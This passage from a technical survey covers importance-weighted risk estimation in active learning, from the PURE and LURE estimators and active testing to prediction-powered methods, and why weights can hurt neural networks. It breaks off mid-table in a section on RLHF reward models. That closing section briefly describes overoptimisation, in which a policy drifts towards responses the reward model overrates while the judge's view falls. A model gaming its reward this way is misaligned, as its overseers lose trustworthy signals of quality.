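The bounds so far depend on the hypothesis class and on how noisy the problem is. Two papers from 2026 use information theory to take the learning algorithm itself into account. For learners that query a stream at random with a floor of p_min, the bound by Futami and Fujisawa on the expected gap between the final model's risk and its weighted training loss is

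(2/(p_min · n)) · Σₜ √(2Iₜ),

where Iₜ is the information that the final model's weighted loss on one member of the t-th pair of twin inputs gives about the coin flip that chose between them, once the pair and the earlier history are known. A model that memorises its training data reveals a lot about the coin flips, while a stable one reveals little.

The floor makes this condition hard to meet. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only if it is below 1. With a floor of 0.1 and equal Iₜ, each loss must provide less than about 0.002 bits of information. With a floor of 0.01, the limit is a hundred times smaller. The bound uses the lowest permitted probability even if the learner rarely queries at that level, so it doesn't account for the advantage of a rule like loss-weighting, which uses small probabilities only where little is at stake.

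Sugiyama and Uchida (2026), in *Pool-based Active Learning as Noisy Lossy Compression*, treat selecting examples from a pool as compressing the pool, and learning as decoding the result. For a given learning algorithm, they derive lower bounds on the error and the number of labels that hold even with the best possible selection. The bounds include terms for overfitting and for how poorly the algorithm's built-in preferences suit the task, so better queries can't fully make up for an unsuitable algorithm.

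### Using the labels for another classifier

People often collect labels before they settle on a final model, or use a fast model to choose examples for a slower one. Importance-weighted labels seem well suited to this because their risk estimates stay unbiased for any later classifier. Active Cover lacks this property because it fills in predicted labels that favour the best hypothesis in its own class.

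An unbiased estimate can still be less precise than one from a random sample. With a floor of 0.1, the learner in the four-group example requests 1,450 labels, about 450 of them from A. A random sample of the same size would include about 650 from A. A later model trained to find a finer pattern within A would do better with the random sample.

*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (van Tulder and Loog, 2022) tests how much this matters. It calls a sample reusable if a different classifier does at least as well with it, on average, as with a random sample of the same size. One of its artificial datasets has two large clusters on a line, with a tiny cluster of the opposite class on each outer side. A linear classifier can't classify the tiny clusters correctly without misclassifying a large one, so it mostly queries near the middle. A support vector machine with a curved boundary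 could classify all four clusters correctly, but it did worse with those queries than with randomly chosen samples, especially when there were few labels.

Large weights caused a different problem in a dataset with two dense clusters surrounded by a thin ring of outliers, each with the opposite label to the nearest cluster. The second classifier was quadratic discriminant analysis, which estimates the centre and spread of each class. With 1,000 unlabelled examples to choose from, its error rate was 3.7% when trained on the weighted active sample and 2.3% when trained on a random one. With 10,000, the rates were 2.1% and 1.6%. In many runs, a single outlier with a large weight distorted the fit. The researchers had to tune the density of the ring to produce this effect, and it did not occur with linear classifiers.

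They then used a linear classifier to select examples from four existing datasets and trained six other types of classifier on them, across 100 random splits. On a dataset of Arabic handwriting, a support vector machine with a polynomial boundary did better with the weighted sample than with a random one, and much worse with uncertainty sampling than with either. On a dataset of mushrooms, the weighted sample was about as good as a random one, and uncertainty sampling was again much worse. In other cases, the weighted sample did worse than a random one. Setting all the weights to 1 often improved the results in those cases, particularly on simulated lung cancer data and for classifiers that estimate the spread of each class. But on the handwriting data, the examples in the weighted sample were useful only with their weights.

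Van Tulder and Loog also looked for conditions that guarantee reuse on every problem. They argue informally that the first classifier, which selects the examples, must be able to represent every hypothesis that the second can, since it may otherwise not collect the labels needed to tell the additional hypotheses apart. The second classifier must also be able to represent the best hypothesis of the first. For small samples, there is still no guarantee unless the second classifier can also represent every intermediate hypothesis of the first. Two classifiers that meet all these conditions are practically the same. With enough labels, the weights still lead any classifier to the best hypothesis in its own class, but an active learner rarely has that many.

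## Weights for a fixed pool and for measuring a finished model

The weights described so far are for a stream. A learner that draws M examples one at a time from a pool of N has no reason to draw any example twice. Each draw then changes what is left for the next, so the stream formula is no longer correct.

### Why the stream formula fails

Suppose a pool holds four examples, on which a fixed hypothesis has losses of 4, 0, 0 and 0. The average loss over the pool is 1. A learner draws two examples without replacement, and on each draw it is seven times as likely to pick the hard example (the one with a loss of 4), if it remains, as each of the others remaining. On the first draw, the probabilities are therefore 0.7 for the hard example and 0.1 for each of the rest. If the hard example is still there for the second draw, its probability is 7/9.

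The hard example enters the sample in 93% of runs, and the unweighted average of the two losses is then 2. In the other runs, the average is 0. Its expected value is therefore 1.87, almost twice the true figure.

Weighting each loss by 1/(N·q), where q is the probability with which the learner drew that example, corrects for uneven probabilities among the remaining examples but leaves out the examples already drawn, so it works only for the first draw. On that draw, the hard example contributes 4/(4 × 0.7) = 1.43 with probability 0.7, so the expected value is 1. The second draw also has an expected value of 1 in the 30% of runs in which the hard example is still in the pool, but it always contributes 0 in the rest. Its expected value is therefore 0.3 overall, and the average of the two draws has an expected value of 0.65 instead of 1.

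The Horvitz–Thompson formula avoids this by using the probability that an example enters the sample at all, which is 0.93 for the hard example. An active learner usually can't calculate that probability, because its later draws depend on the labels it has already seen, and it would need to know what it would have drawn after seeing other labels. Ganti and Gray (2012) instead returned each example to the pool after drawing it, which makes the stream formula valid again but means that some draws pick examples that already have labels.

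### PURE and LURE

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, solve the problem by adding back the losses that the learner already knows. Let Lₘ be the loss on the m-th example drawn and qₘ the probability with which the learner drew it. Each draw then gives an estimate

aₘ = Lₘ/(N·qₘ) + (L₁ + … + Lₘ₋₁)/N.

Given the earlier draws, the expected value of the first term is the total loss of the remaining examples divided by N. The second term is the exact contribution of the examples already drawn. The expected value of their sum is the pool average, whatever the earlier draws were, so every aₘ is unbiased. As in a stream, qₘ may depend on labels the learner has already seen but not on any others.

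The average of the aₘ is the plain unbiased risk estimator, or PURE. It gives early draws more weight than late ones, because each loss appears in its own term and again in every later term. If the learner draws two of the four examples uniformly at random, PURE gives them weights of 1.25 and 0.75, although there is no bias to correct. If the learner draws all four this way, the weights are 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25, so PURE can differ from the pool average even when every loss is known.

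The levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, removes this dependence on order. Any weighted average of the aₘ is also unbiased, provided that its coefficients cₘ are fixed in advance. With such coefficients, the total weight on the m-th loss is

vₘ = cₘ/(N·qₘ) + (cₘ₊₁ + … + c_M)/N.

Farquhar and colleagues choose the coefficients so that vₘ has an expected value of 1 on every draw. Since N − m + 1 examples are left at draw m, the expected value of 1/(N·qₘ) is (N − m + 1)/N, and the requirement becomes

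(N − m + 1)·cₘ + cₘ₊₁ + … + c_M = N, for every m.

For the last draw, this gives c_M = N/(N − M + 1). Subtracting each equation from the one before it gives cₘ = cₘ₊₁ · (N − m − 1)/(N − m + 1), so the other coefficients follow by working backwards:

cₘ = N(N − M) / ((N − m)(N − m + 1)).

These coefficients add up to M. Substituting them into vₘ gives the final formula:

LURE = (1/M) · Σₘ vₘLₘ, where vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)·qₘ) − 1).

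The coefficients grow with m, which makes sense because exactly known losses make up more of the later estimates. All the weights are 1 if every draw is uniform or if the learner labels the whole pool. In the second case, LURE equals the pool average.

In the pool of four, LURE gives the hard example a weight of 0.57 if it is picked first and 0.43 if it is picked second. Any other example gets a weight of 2 if it is picked first.

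| When the learner draws the hard example | Chance | Unweighted average | PURE | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 2 | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| Second | 23.3% | 2 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Never | 6.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 1.87 | 1 | 1 |

The standard deviation is 0.36 for PURE's estimates and 0.29 for LURE's. An unweighted estimate from two random draws is also unbiased, but it is always either 0 or 2, with a standard deviation of 1. Favouring the hard example therefore makes the estimate much more precise, once the weights have removed the bias.

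Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE's variance is no larger than PURE's if the weighted losses, suitably scaled, don't become more variable as labelling goes on. Both estimators converge to the population risk if the pool grows in proportion to the number of labels and every remaining example's chance of being picked next is always at least a fixed fraction of 1/N.

### Giving every example a chance

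Uncertainty sampling always queries the top-ranked example, so it has no probabilities to weight by. One simple way to supply them is to apply a softmax to the scores, which makes each example's probability proportional to e^(β · score). The larger β is, the closer the draws stay to the top of the ranking. Another way is to draw at random with a small probability ε and take the top-ranked example the rest of the time.

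The choice affects how useful the labels are. Suppose a learner labels 100 examples from a pool of 1,000, with ε = 0.1. On the first draw, the top-ranked example gets a LURE weight of 0.10 and any other gets 9.1. In an average over 100 labels, a weight of 0.10 contributes one thousandth, so the top-ranked example represents only itself. The ten or so random draws have to represent nearly all the rest of the pool. The estimate is unbiased, but it is about as noisy as one from ten random labels, unless the top-ranked examples include most of the large losses. A softmax with a moderate β avoids such a sharp difference in weights.

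If the learner can never draw some set I of examples, PURE and LURE have exactly the same bias:

E[estimate] − R = −E[(1/N) · Σ Lₙ], summed over the examples n in I.

Both estimators count the missing losses as zero. In Dasgupta's four-group example, a learner that never draws from B would estimate the error rate of the cut in C at 0% instead of 5%, and so would prefer it to the best cut. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the bias may sometimes be small enough to tolerate, but a learner comparing hypotheses can't easily tell when it is, since one hypothesis may get an example right that another gets wrong.

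### Labelling to measure a model

The derivation of LURE assumes that the hypothesis was chosen without using the labels in the estimate. This holds when a model is finished and someone only wants to know its error rate on a pool of unlabelled test examples, a use that Kossen and colleagues developed in 2021 under the name active testing. The assumption fails during training, where LURE's weights can make a neural network worse.

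For measurement, the best examples to label are those with large losses. If the probability of each draw is proportional to the loss, Lₘ/(N·qₘ) is the same whichever example is drawn, and every aₘ equals the pool average. In the pool of four, the hard example would always be drawn first, with a weight of 0.5, and LURE would give 0.5 × 4/2 = 1 in every run. The other examples could never be drawn first, but this doesn't bias the estimate because their losses are zero.

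Nobody can sample this way, because computing the losses requires the labels. Active testing therefore uses a second model, called a surrogate, to predict how likely each label is, and draws examples with probability proportional to √E[L²], the square root of the expected squared loss. For a loss that counts errors, this is the square root of the estimated chance of an error. An example with a 25% chance of error is five times as likely to be drawn as one with a 1% chance, rather than 25 times. The square root appears because an example's contribution to the variance depends on its squared loss. It also gives some protection when the surrogate underestimates an example's loss.

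How well this works depends on how closely the probabilities follow the losses. Farquhar and colleagues tested it by fixing a model and estimating its risk from actively chosen labels. One model was a straight line, evaluated on a pool of 101 points, five of them clustered away from the rest. The query rule favoured points far from those already labelled. Over 1,000 runs, the unweighted average overestimated the risk, while PURE and LURE were right on average but varied a lot, because distance was a poor guide to the loss. Another model was a neural network for reading handwritten digits, and its data had unbalanced classes and some wrong labels. Its query rule favoured images on which plausible versions of the network disagreed, and the weighted estimates varied about as much as the unweighted ones, or less.

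### Correcting a cheap prediction

Often a general-purpose model can predict every label in the pool at almost no cost. Scoring the finished model against those predictions gives an error estimate without any human labels, but the estimate is biased wherever the predictions are wrong. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use the predictions in a way that keeps the estimate unbiased. Let L̃ᵢ be the loss on example i if the predicted label were correct, and let R̃ be the average of these over the whole pool, which is known exactly. The true average loss can be written as

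R = (1/N) · Σᵢ [Lᵢ − λ(L̃ᵢ − R̃)],

because the terms L̃ᵢ − R̃ add up to zero. Their method, PPAT, applies LURE's weights to the quantities in square brackets, which are called residualised losses. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary LURE.

Suppose the predicted losses in the pool of four are 3, 1, 0 and 0, which also average 1. With λ = 1, the residualised losses are 2, 0, 1 and 1. They have the same average as the true losses of 4, 0, 0 and 0 but are much closer together. With two random draws, the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 1 to 0.41. Bad predictions could have raised the standard deviation, but the estimate would have stayed unbiased.

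With the best λ, the variance is 1 − ρ² times LURE's for the same query probabilities, where ρ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.9 would leave 19% of the variance. The best λ is unknown, so the researchers tried 1, a more cautious 0.5, and a value estimated from the labels collected so far. Estimating λ introduces a small bias that disappears as labels accumulate. PPAT also changes which examples are chosen for labelling, drawing them in proportion to the expected size of the residualised loss. It therefore favours examples on which the prediction used in the correction is likely to be misleading.

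Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested PPAT on four numerical tabular datasets and three image datasets, with 500 labels per run and 1,000 runs. For the tabular datasets, they trained the model under test on 250 rows and used the rest as the pool. PPAT's predictions came from TabPFN-2.5, a pretrained model for tabular data, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The table below gives the median squared error of the estimates, in millionths, for a dataset of metabolic pathways and for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs.

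| Method | Metabolic pathways | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws, plain average | 410 | 1,300 |
| LURE | 14 | 2,500 |
| PPAT, λ = 1 | 4.0 | 170 |
| PPAT, λ = 0.5 | 11 | 100 |
| PPAT, estimated λ | 4.8 | 120 |

LURE's error was about a thirtieth of the error from random draws on the pathways, but nearly double it on CIFAR-10, probably because the surrogate predicted the CIFAR-10 losses badly and so gave some points with large losses a low probability of being drawn. LURE's 90% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 68% of the CIFAR-10 runs, compared with 89% to 90% for PPAT. A poor surrogate affects PPAT less because the weights have less variation to magnify.

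The predictions accounted for part of the gain. On the four datasets where the researchers separated the two effects, random draws with the correction beat both plain random draws and LURE, and PPAT's query probabilities reduced the error further. PPAT wasn't always the best method, though. On CIFAR-10, active statistical inference, an earlier method by Zrnic and Candès that also adds a weighted correction to predictions, had a median squared error of 98 millionths.

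Some performance measures compare pairs of examples instead of averaging a separate loss for each one. The area under the ROC curve, for instance, is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. If each example has a 5% chance of being labelled, both examples in a pair have a 0.25% chance of being labelled, so the pair gets a weight of 400. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, reduce the variance that such large weights cause by dividing by the sum of the weights in the sample instead of by the number of pairs in the pool. This adds a bias that vanishes as the data grow. They also reserve 30% of the labelling budget for uniform sampling, so every example's chance of being labelled is at least 30% of what it would be under uniform sampling. For these measures, the best examples to query are those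 whose average contribution over all their pairings would change most if the prediction were wrong. A large error in the predicted label doesn't always change that contribution much.

### Updating the predictions during labelling

PPAT's experiments kept the cheap predictions fixed. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, update them after every label. Their method, PAI, estimates the average of some outcome y over a pool, such as the share of benchmark questions that a language model answers correctly. Before each draw, it fills in the known outcomes and predicts the rest. It then draws an example and corrects the total by that example's prediction error:

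φₜ = (1/N) · (known outcomes + predictions for the others) + (yₜ − ŷₜ)/(N·qₜ).

The final estimate is the plain average of the φₜ. If all the predictions were zero, φₜ would equal aₘ and the method would be PURE. The estimate stays unbiased even though the predictions change, because each prediction is fixed before the draw that tests it.

Wu and colleagues compared PAI with other methods on eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, labelling between 2.5% and 25% of each pool. Half of the probability on each draw was uniform, and the other half favoured examples with uncertain predictions. They judged precision by the estimated variance, which is only meaningful if the confidence intervals contain the true value about as often as they should. The intervals did so on seven of the eight datasets.

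On five of those seven datasets, PAI was more precise than uniform sampling without predictions at every budget. On the other two, which cover chemical compounds tested against HIV and a survey about online scams, it was less precise at every budget. A simpler method, which samples uniformly and corrects the same predictions, was more precise than PAI on those two datasets and on a malware dataset. PPAT was also more precise than PAI on these three datasets at every budget, but PAI was more precise than PPAT at most budgets on the remaining four.

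The updates explain much of this pattern. On the three datasets where PAI did worse than both methods, the first update tended to make the predictions worse. When Wu and colleagues stopped updating the model, PAI did better than the uniform method on all three. On the three datasets where updates improved the predictions, PAI lost its advantage over both methods when the updates stopped. PAI is especially sensitive to bad updates because it uses the predictions twice, to choose examples and to fill in missing outcomes.

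The eighth dataset shows that an unbiased method can still give misleading results in a single run. It contains 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With 2.5% of them labelled, PAI's 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate in only 64.6% of runs and PPAT's in 63.4%, compared with 92.1% for uniform sampling. The initial model had given 39 of the frauds less than a 1% chance of being fraudulent. A transaction whose predicted chance is close to zero is selected almost only in the half of the draws that are uniform, so it has about a 1.3% chance of being labelled at this budget. If all 39 had predictions that close to zero, about six runs in ten would find none of them, compared with fewer than four in ten under uniform sampling. Such a run underestimates the fraud rate, and it also underestimates the uncertainty because its sample contains none of the large corrections.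 The runs that do find one make up for this in the average, but that doesn't help someone who labels a pool only once.

### When the selection probabilities are unknown

All these methods set the query probabilities, so the probabilities are known. If the sample was selected some other way, an evaluator has to estimate them, and the weights are only as accurate as the estimates.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how much bias such weights can leave. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, and it is faithful if the answer really depends on it. One way to test this is to change a value in an intermediate step and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Some evaluations look only at problems that the model originally answered correctly. If A = 1 means that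 the model passes the test and C = 1 that its original answer was correct, this selection changes the measured pass rate by

P(A = 1 | C = 1) − P(A = 1) = Cov(A, C)/P(C = 1).

The two rates are equal only if correctness and passing are uncorrelated. Pan and Pan tested GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic problems, each paired with an edited version in which one intermediate value was different. The model passed on 50.7% of all the problems and on 58.1% of the 515 it had originally answered correctly, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the two smallest could be due to chance. Counting unreadable answers as failures made all the gaps somewhat larger.

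Correct answers were more common on short problems, so Pan and Pan estimated each problem's chance of selection from its number of editable operations and weighted the correct answers by the inverse of that chance. This removed only 23% to 34% of GLM-5.3's gap, depending on how they estimated the chance. The weights restored the right mix of short and long problems, but among problems of the same length, the model still had a higher pass rate on those it had answered correctly. It passed on 41.5% of the 123 problems with eight operations, but on half of the 44 that it had answered correctly. Those 44 all get the same weight because they have the same number of operations, so weighting can't remove the difference. The cycling survey had the same problem when cyclists were more willing to respond than other people of the same kind.

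Pan and Pan had a better solution than weighting for these problems. A program could calculate the right answer to every edited problem, so they could test the model on all 1,000, whether or not its original answer was correct. Most questions in ordinary language have no such program, and Pan and Pan advise evaluators who lack one to state that their score describes only the selected answers.

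## Why unbiased weights can make neural networks worse

Farquhar and colleagues found that training with LURE's weights improved straight-line fits but made neural networks slightly worse. One would expect removing sampling bias from the training loss to produce a better model, but LURE's guarantee doesn't cover training, which uses the labels to choose the model.

Most researchers who combine active learning with neural networks don't use weights. Farquhar and colleagues looked at 15 highly cited papers on this combination and found that only two mentioned the bias and none corrected it. Many of the unweighted methods still work well, which also needs an explanation.

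### Training with and without weights

In the first experiment, the learner fitted a straight line to points from a wavy curve. The pool and query rule were the same as in the test of LURE on a fixed line, and the learner labelled between 10 and 100 of the 101 points. It picked too many points from the small outlying cluster, which pulled the unweighted line towards it. The weighted line stayed close to the line that fitting the whole pool would have given. Over 1,000 runs, the weighted line's test loss was nearly the lowest possible, even with few labels.

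The second experiment trained a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its parameters instead of a single setting, to classify MNIST's handwritten digits. The network had about 80,000 parameters. The researchers made the pool difficult by giving 10% of the images random labels and including 100 times as many zeros as nines. The learner started with labels for 10 randomly chosen images and added one label at a time, again favouring images on which plausible versions of the network disagreed. After every third query, the researchers trained separate networks on the same labelled images, one without importance weights, one with PURE and one with LURE, so any difference between the networks came from the weights.

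Over 45 runs, the weighted networks had a slightly higher test loss than the unweighted ones, and their accuracy suffered a little more. The gap was small compared with the variation between runs. The result was surprising because LURE was unbiased and had the lowest variance of the three estimators when used to measure a fixed network.

The researchers describe changing the mix of digits only in the training images, so the weights may have fitted the networks to a different mix from the one in the test set. That can't fully explain the harm, because weights also slightly worsened results on a balanced version of MNIST. The results were similar on Fashion-MNIST, with a smaller network, and with query rules that followed the ranking more closely or less closely. Weights made little difference with Monte Carlo dropout, a method that needs less computation and gets varied predictions by randomly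 switching off parts of the network.

Even a small effect can change which method looks better. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, compared the Bayesian network with Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST. The Bayesian network did better when both were trained without importance weights, but dropout did better when both were trained with them. On Fashion-MNIST, the Bayesian network did better either way.

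### Two errors in opposite directions

Farquhar and colleagues attribute the harm to a second bias, which comes from overfitting. Suppose a network's true loss is 0.5. Its loss on a representative set of training examples might be only 0.3, because it has partly memorised them. But if the training examples are harder than average, their unweighted loss might be 0.5, because the sampling bias cancels the overfitting bias. Weights would remove only the sampling bias.

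To measure overfitting bias, the researchers trained a model on actively chosen labels and computed

overfitting bias = r − LURE(θ*),

where θ* stands for the trained parameters, r is their loss on test data, and LURE is the weighted loss on the training labels. Since LURE removes the sampling bias, they attributed the remaining gap to overfitting. They measured the sampling bias separately, by fixing a model and comparing its unweighted loss on actively chosen examples with its loss on all of them. The account predicts a different effect of weights depending on which bias is larger.

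| Relative size of the biases | Predicted effect of weights | Where the researchers found it | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias much larger | Help | Straight line | Helped |
| Overfitting bias much larger | Make no difference | Bayesian network, Fashion-MNIST | Slight harm |
| Similar size, opposite signs | Can do harm | Bayesian network, MNIST | Slight harm |

The Fashion-MNIST result doesn't quite fit this explanation. The two MNIST measurements also come from different networks, with sampling bias measured on a network trained on 1,000 images and overfitting bias on networks trained during active learning.

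The argument also has a gap. Training only compares parameter settings, so adding 0.2 to the loss of every setting wouldn't change which one it picks. For the cancellation to produce a better network, hard examples would have to raise the loss most for the settings that overfit most. Farquhar and colleagues suggest something like this when they describe the sampling bias as an improvised form of regularisation, a term for techniques that discourage overfitting. But their measurements show only that the two biases have opposite signs and, on MNIST, similar sizes. Farquhar's thesis presents the account as a hypothesis.

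### A network that overfits less

If weights don't help because the network overfits, they should help a network that overfits less. Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*. A depth uncertainty network averages the predictions of networks with different numbers of layers and learns from the data how much each depth should count. It can rely on shallow, simple networks when there are few labels and shift to deeper ones as labels accumulate.

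The researchers used nine standard regression datasets with between 308 and 45,730 examples, and repeated nearly all the experiments 40 times. They started by labelling 20 or 50 randomly chosen examples and usually added 20 at a time. On the three datasets that the paper discusses in detail, the new networks had less overfitting bias than networks with Monte Carlo dropout. LURE removed the sampling bias as intended, but training with it left the test loss essentially unchanged.

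This counts against the cancellation account only if sampling bias was larger than overfitting bias, and the paper contradicts itself on that point. The introduction says sampling bias was larger, but the results section says overfitting bias was larger on those three datasets. If the results section is right, the account predicts that weights would make no difference, which is what happened. *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning* (2021), a companion paper by the same researchers, adds that the reduction in overfitting tended to appear only on datasets where the new networks also predicted better than dropout.

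Murray and colleagues propose a different explanation. A model's expected squared error, leaving out noise in the labels, is

bias² + variance,

where the variance measures how much the trained model changes from one training sample to another. Weights reduce the bias but can increase the variance. In a neural network, the two effects might roughly balance. A straight line has so few parameters that a small number of labels already determine it well, so weights add little variance. On this view, overfitting is part of the variance. It adds to the error from sampling bias and can't cancel it.

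LURE's low variance on a fixed network doesn't rule out this explanation, because training depends on the gradient of the loss, not on its level. Drawing examples in proportion to their losses is best for estimating the loss. Farquhar and colleagues show that the best way to estimate the gradient for one parameter is to draw examples in proportion to the size of their gradients for that parameter, so each parameter has its own best probabilities. A sampling rule can therefore give a precise estimate of the loss and a noisy estimate of its gradient. Neither group split the trained networks' error into bias and variance, so the experiments don't show which of the two explanations is right.

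### When a network can fit every label

Weights matter in the four-group example because every threshold misclassifies something, and the weights determine which errors count more. A model that allows several cuts can classify all four groups correctly. Its weighted error is then zero with any weights, because there are no errors to trade off.

Large neural networks are often in this position, at least on their training data. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect on that number. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models gave a test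 image the same label. Networks with the same class weights but different random starts agreed 78% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks, which makes agreement more likely. The class weights also lost their effect when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

The logistic loss shows why this can happen. Let m measure how strongly a model's output favours the correct label. When m is large, the loss is close to e^(−m), and a weight of w changes it to

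w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

Weighting an example by 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing its m by ln 256, or about 5.5. That change is large when m is 6 but negligible when m is 600. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs always reduces the loss further, so m keeps growing. For linear models, Soudry and colleagues had proved that the boundary ends up where its distance to the nearest examples is greatest. That location depends on the positions of the examples, not their weights.

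The same reasoning explains why L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. The penalty stops m from growing indefinitely. The weights' influence therefore depends on the penalty's strength, which is a practical problem because people usually set that strength for other reasons. Dropout carries no such penalty and didn't restore the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also restored some of it, for reasons that are less clear.

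Later work mostly supports these findings. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained them formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) summarises the theory as showing that weights on common losses don't change the final model, though they can speed up training on unbalanced data. For large models, it also cites a remedy that changes the shape of the loss so that some classes need a wider margin, instead of multiplying the loss by a constant. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) again found that the effect of weighting fades during training. An L2 penalty restored the effect for two classes of CIFAR-10 images but not in an experiment with unbalanced classes, so the penalty isn't a dependable fix.

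Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied the period before the effect fades. They trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits only at step 183. With weights, it had improved on all four by step 70. These figures come from the training images.

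In a simplified mathematical model, the time a network needs to learn a distinction is proportional to 1/σ, where σ measures how prominent the distinction is in the labels. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, σ is about √R times as large for distinctions among the common classes as for those among the rare ones. With R = 10, the network therefore takes about three times as long to learn to tell the rare classes apart. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency make the learning times roughly equal, but the network reaches the same final solution with or without them.

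The fading effect of weights during training can explain why LURE doesn't help a neural network, but not why it would do harm, since a fully trained network would be much the same with or without them. Farquhar and colleagues stopped training early, using 1,000 separate labelled images to decide when, so their weights could still have an effect. That effect also differs from the one Zhao and Thrampoulidis studied, because the weights in their study increase the influence of rare classes, whereas LURE reduces the influence of the unusual examples that an active learner deliberately selects.

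### Shifting phases

A recent account suggests that the importance of sampling bias changes as labels accumulate. Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, start from a bound of the form

true risk ≤ training loss + mismatch + complexity + confidence term.

The mismatch term is the distance between the labelled inputs and the population, the complexity term measures how flexible the model is on the labelled inputs, and the confidence term shrinks as labels accumulate. According to this analysis, the best query rule at any time is the one that reduces whichever term currently matters most.

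They couldn't compute these terms for neural networks, so they tracked substitutes, including the difference in class frequencies between the labelled set and the full dataset, the distance from other images to the nearest labelled one, the spacing of the labelled images, the size of the network's parameters, and the drop in loss on each new batch after retraining. They fitted straight-line segments to these measurements to find where the trends changed.

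On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, the best query strategy changed at about 6,700 and 37,900 labels. Choosing typical images worked best at first, by about two percentage points of accuracy. Spreading queries widely worked best in the middle, and uncertainty sampling and related methods worked best at the end. When the learner used features from a network already trained on unlabelled images, the changes came much earlier, at about 700 and 11,000 labels.

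The evidence for exactly three phases is weaker than the evidence that the best rule changes. The researchers chose three segments partly by a statistical criterion that penalises extra ones, but the criterion kept improving up to five segments on all four combinations of dataset and features. Their proof that the phases must shift also relies on too strong an assumption, that the mismatch vanishes as long as the learner eventually gives every region some chance of a query. In the four-group example, a learner that queries all of C and a tenth of everything else meets this condition, yet C supplies about 34% of its labels instead of 5%, however long the stream runs. In a finite pool, the mismatch does vanish once the learner has labelled everything.

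Machnio and colleagues compared query rules and did not test weights, so their early-phase results need not conflict with the finding that sampling bias can help a network with few labels. Querying typical images gives the network new information about common inputs, while weighting only changes how much the existing labels count.

### When to weight

The case for weights is clearest for evaluating a finished model, because the goal is then to estimate the true loss and training can't interfere with the estimate. The case is also strong for simple models that can't fit the data exactly, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Kimura and Hino cite a 2023 result by Gogolashvili and colleagues that weighting can be needed even for flexible, non-parametric models, whose complexity can grow with the data, if they are misspecified.

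For a neural network with few labels, training without weights is the better default. The harm from weights was slight, and the evidence for it comes from small networks and simple images, but the experiments with neural networks give little sign of a benefit either. Farquhar and colleagues expect weights to be more useful when the model overfits little, when the query probabilities closely follow the losses, and when the data are very unbalanced. They expect less benefit if the pool differs from the data the model will be used on, since that difference may be larger than the bias the queries introduce.

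A compromise is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, a weight of 100 becomes 10. The estimate is then biased again, but Kimura and Hino report that it is more stable when the sample is small.

Random queries are still useful without the weights, because even a flexible model can't learn the labels of a group like B without seeing some of them. If the learner records the query probabilities, it can train one model with weights and one without, then compare them on a randomly drawn test set.

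## Reward models trained on a model's own outputs

Developers often train a language model on judgements of the responses it writes. Researchers then call the model a policy, because it gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the language model on example responses. The result is the first policy.
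2. For each prompt, sample two responses from this policy and ask a judge which is better.
3. Train a reward model to predict the judge's choices. It gives each response a score r, and the predicted chance that the judge prefers response a to response b is 1/(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).
4. Use reinforcement learning to change the policy so that its responses get higher scores.

The last step usually penalizes KL divergence from the first policy, which measures how far the policy has moved. This divergence is the average, over the current policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the first policy. PPO, a common algorithm for this step, also limits the size of each update.

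A classical active learner chooses from inputs that exist independently of it. Here the learner generates the examples itself, so the judge can only compare responses that the policy is likely to produce. The target population also shifts, because the reward model has to be accurate on the current policy's responses, and every update changes them. Labelled pairs that were representative when the judge saw them become less so as training continues. If the policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, the scores keep rising while the judge's opinion of the responses stagnates or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

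### Early labels and later responses

Suppose a judge compares summaries, and the reward model can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". The judge prefers the longer of two short summaries because it leaves out less, and the shorter of two long ones because it has less padding. When comparing a short summary with a long one, the judge picks the long one half the time. The first policy writes short summaries 80% of the time, and a later policy writes them 20% of the time.

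| Pair | Judge prefers | Share under the first policy | Share under the later policy | Ratio of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
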